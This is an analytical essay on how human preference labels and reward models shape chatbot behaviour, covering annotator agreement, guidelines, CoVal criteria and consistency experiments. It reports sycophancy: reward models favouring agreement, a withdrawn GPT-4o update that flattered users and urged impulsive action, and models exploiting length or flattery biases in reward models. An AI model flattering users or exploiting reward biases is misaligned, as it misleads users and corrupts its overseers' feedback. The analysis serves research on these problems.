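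Chatbot Arena voters judge answers to their own prompts, so the voter may have made the invalid claim. Anthropic's crowd workers judged answers as if they had written the requests. Bhattacharjee and colleagues think such differences in the task partly explain why the datasets disagree. They conclude that the results weaken the simple explanation that human feedback teaches models to flatter because people generally like agreement.

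A weak preference can still have a large effect after training. In Anthropic's data, excluding ties, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one 59 percent of the time, which corresponds to a Bradley-Terry score gap of about 0.35. Suppose a reward model gives every agreeable answer this bonus, and a chatbot initially agrees with users half the time. If reinforcement learning multiplies each answer's probability by e^(β × score), the chatbot will agree 97 percent of the time when β is 10. A reward model that distinguished valid claims from invalid ones would avoid this problem, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that a model trained on a dataset with many valid claims may learn a general link between agreement and reward.

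### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act impulsively. The company began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

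Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's test questions, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off. OpenAI released the model because of the users' response and later said this was "the wrong call". None of OpenAI's pre-release tests specifically measured flattery.

OpenAI did not report how often users agreed with each other, so this is a case of several favorable measurements failing together, not specifically of high agreement being misleading. The ratings may have accurately reflected what users liked at the time. In its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A thumbs-up can be a valid measure of whether someone enjoyed an answer but a poor measure of whether it was good for them.

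### Biases that reward models share

Newer reward models still reward agreeing with the user. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on questions where the user suggested an answer, and all five showed a statistically significant bias towards agreeing. Four recent models did substantially better than an older one.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) tested reward models on prompts that contained a misconception. For each prompt, it generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then compared the average scores of the two groups. The answers that agreed scored higher on a significant share of the prompts, at similar rates across several reward model designs.

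Reward models can therefore agree with each other and all be wrong. When Yeh and colleagues looked for mistakes in Anthropic's labels, they treated a label as suspect if eight reward models rejected it. That method works for careless mistakes, but it cannot find a bias that all eight models learned from similar data. It could also flag a correct label from an annotator who did not share the bias.

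The biases are also hard to separate. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that reward models treat confidence as a sign of quality, which encourages a chatbot to replace hedged answers with confident ones whether or not the confidence is justified. It also describes a study by Beigi and colleagues in which a model trained to exploit only a reward model's preference for longer answers also became more flattering, and one trained to exploit only the preference for flattery also wrote longer answers. Removing all preference for length would be a mistake, however, since longer answers score higher partly because they contain more information.

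### Agreement made by guidelines and filters

Developers often raise agreement on purpose. In HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues raised kappa for helpfulness from 0.47 to 0.79 by clarifying the guidelines and filtering the labels. Agreement could have risen because annotators now understood the question, or because they had learned which answer the developer wanted.

Guidelines help when a question is vague. For example, once HelpSteer2's annotators had a rule for replies that contradict earlier ones, they could all judge the same thing when they scored coherence.

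Wang and colleagues' results partly support this view. They trained the same Llama model on HelpSteer2 and on the original HelpSteer, which had one annotator per answer. On RewardBench, which tests whether reward models score the better of two answers higher, the model scored 88.8 percent with HelpSteer2 and 66.1 percent with the original. HelpSteer2 also used answers from stronger and more varied models, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to better agreement.

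But the improvement disappeared on a separate part of RewardBench drawn from older preference datasets, where the model scored 66.5 percent with HelpSteer2 and 67.7 percent with the original. The newer labels made the model much better at recognising answers that the benchmark's designers considered right, but no better at predicting what other groups of annotators preferred. Noise in the older labels limits every model's score, though a commercial model from Cohere reached 78.2 percent.

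Guidelines can also replace the annotator's judgment with that of whoever wrote them. For example, an annotator who likes full sentences can follow HelpSteer2's guidelines and rate a bare "No" as more helpful than a full sentence. Her label then agrees with the other annotators' labels, and the reward model learns NVIDIA's preference instead of hers.

Suppose half of annotators prefer short answers and half prefer long ones. If the guidelines tell them to choose the short answer and each annotator complies 95 percent of the time, two annotators will agree on 90.5 percent of pairs (0.95² + 0.05²). Guidelines that favored long answers would produce the same agreement with the opposite labels. *Bridging the Gap* describes a less deliberate version of this problem, in which unclear instructions lead annotators to do a slightly different task from the intended one.

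Hosking and colleagues found that a checklist can change what people reward. Some of their workers checked an answer for a list of errors before rating its overall quality, while others gave only an overall rating. For almost every type of error, the overall ratings were more closely related to the error in the group with the checklist. The checklist may have drawn attention to errors people already cared about, or people may have given errors more weight because they were listed. They may also have lowered their overall rating to be consistent with an error they had just marked.

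Filtering out annotators who often disagree with the rest can remove the people who are right. Suppose eight of ten annotators prefer a confident false answer, and the other two look up the claim and reject it. Two randomly chosen annotators agree 64 percent of the time. If the developer removes the two who checked, agreement rises to 100 percent, but all the remaining labels are wrong.

A developer could test whether the guidelines clarified annotators' own views or whether annotators were just following them. The developer would collect labels before and after annotators read the guidelines, then ask those who changed their labels whether they agree with the rule. Annotators whose views the rule had clarified would say yes. The developer could also compare the labels with the choices of users who never saw the guidelines.

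### Asking for reasons

Annotators can also help write the criteria. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI tried this with participants in its collective alignment study. After ranking four answers to a prompt, participants rated six criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this) and could add their own. For example, in answers to a prompt about whether a universal basic income would help the American economy, they wanted evidence from real trials and arguments on both sides.

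The researchers used these ratings to score new answers. Each criterion that an answer met added its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion that 16 people rated at 8 would add 16, while one that a single person wrote and rated at 10 would add 10. They divided the total by the highest achievable score. They also made a shorter list for each prompt, with up to four popular criteria that did not conflict.

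To test the scores, 982 people ranked three answers to each of up to 20 prompts. About 300 of them had not taken part before. When two answers had different scores, individuals preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60 percent of the time. The scores matched the crowd's combined ranking more often, on 75 percent of pairs with the full criteria and 76 percent with the short lists.

Both results are possible because the crowd was divided. Suppose 70 percent of people prefer one answer in every pair, and the scores identify the more popular answer 76 percent of the time. The scores will match an individual's choice about 60 percent of the time (0.76 × 0.7 + 0.24 × 0.3). Even scores that always identified the more popular answer would match an individual's choice only 70 percent of the time.

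Hitzig and colleagues show the agreement between raters as a line on their chart but do not state its value. In the example, two people would agree 58 percent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), slightly less often than the scores match one person's choice. So a predictor that exceeds the agreement between raters may still be well short of the best possible result.

The test may have favored the criteria, because a language model had rewritten one of the three answers to each prompt to satisfy some of them. On the original answers, the scores matched the crowd's ranking on only 61 percent of pairs with the full criteria and 58 percent with the short lists, even though many of the criteria came from people who had just read those answers. Hitzig and colleagues say that the two tests are hard to compare because the original answers had a wider range of scores. But they also found that people's preferences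 are easier to predict when scores differ more, so the wider range should have increased agreement on the original answers.

Written criteria do not remove a shared bias. If everyone likes confident answers, people may write a criterion that asks for clear and decisive answers. But a reader can see that criterion, object to it and recalculate the scores without it, which isn't possible when a label records only that A is better.

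The short lists can hide disagreement, as other filters do. One participant wanted no religious commentary on the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, while another wanted the Islamic context. Neither request appears in the short list. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that these lists often reflect the dominant views among their participants.

### Reconsidering cases side by side

People can sometimes correct their own judgments when they see two similar cases together. *Fallible but improvable* tested this with pairs of morally equivalent cases. A well-known pair, from Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, describes the same medical program as saving 200 of 600 people or as letting 400 die.

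In the main experiment, 1,313 people judged five pairs on a six-point scale. They gave different answers to the two cases in 62 percent of pairs. They then judged the cases again, in one of three ways. Some saw them separately, as before. Others saw each pair on one screen, and a third group first looked at their earlier answers and said whether these were consistent. The researchers added up the gaps between paired answers to give each person an inconsistency score from 0 to 25:

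| Result | Separate screens | Side by side | Side by side after the consistency question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, first round | 5.11 | 5.10 | 5.26 |
| Average score, second round | 3.68 | 2.98 | 2.82 |
| Average reduction per person | 23% | 38% | 48% |
| Inconsistent pairs fully resolved | 38% | 52% | 51% |

Seeing the cases together clearly helped. The extra question did not produce a statistically significant further reduction, and it did not change the share of pairs that people fully resolved. Some people recognised that their answers were inconsistent and left them unchanged.

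Random changes of mind would not explain the lower average scores, because they would create inconsistencies as often as they removed them. But people may have guessed that the researchers wanted consistent answers. Both rounds also took place in one short experiment, so the results do not show whether the revised judgments last.

Consistency does not show which judgment was right. Someone who rates one case 5 and its equivalent 2 can remove the inconsistency by rating both 5 or both 2, and either change improves her measured consistency equally. If most people changed the correct rating to match the wrong one, their labels would become more consistent but less valid.

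Still, a developer could use the method to look for a known bias. For example, she could show annotators confident and cautious wordings of the same claim side by side and ask how likely each version is to be true. Annotators who had trusted the confident version more might notice that only the tone had changed.

### Thinking longer and talking it over

Evidence that reflection improves moral judgment is mixed. *Fallible but improvable* cites two studies from 2015. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that philosophers' biased judgments persisted despite training, expertise and reflection. Horne, Powell and Hummel reported that a single counterexample can lead people to revise a moral belief. People may therefore need a specific conflict to think about as well as more time.

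Without such a prompt, reflection seems to change few answers. Most of the changes Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong saw when they repeated dilemmas looked like wavering.

These studies concern individual judgment, but annotation teams often settle disagreements by discussion. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues checked their AI grader, three of them labeled the examples separately, discussed the ones they disagreed about, and then finalized their labels. Discussion can correct an error if one person noticed a detail that the others missed and can point to it.

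Discussion among annotators can also produce agreement without improving accuracy. The majority vote of five annotators who each answer independently and are right 70 percent of the time can be right 84 percent of the time. If they talk first and all adopt the view of the most confident person, who is no more accurate than the rest, they will always agree but be right only 70 percent of the time. A developer who recorded their labels before and after the discussion could see who changed their answer and whether the group followed one speaker.
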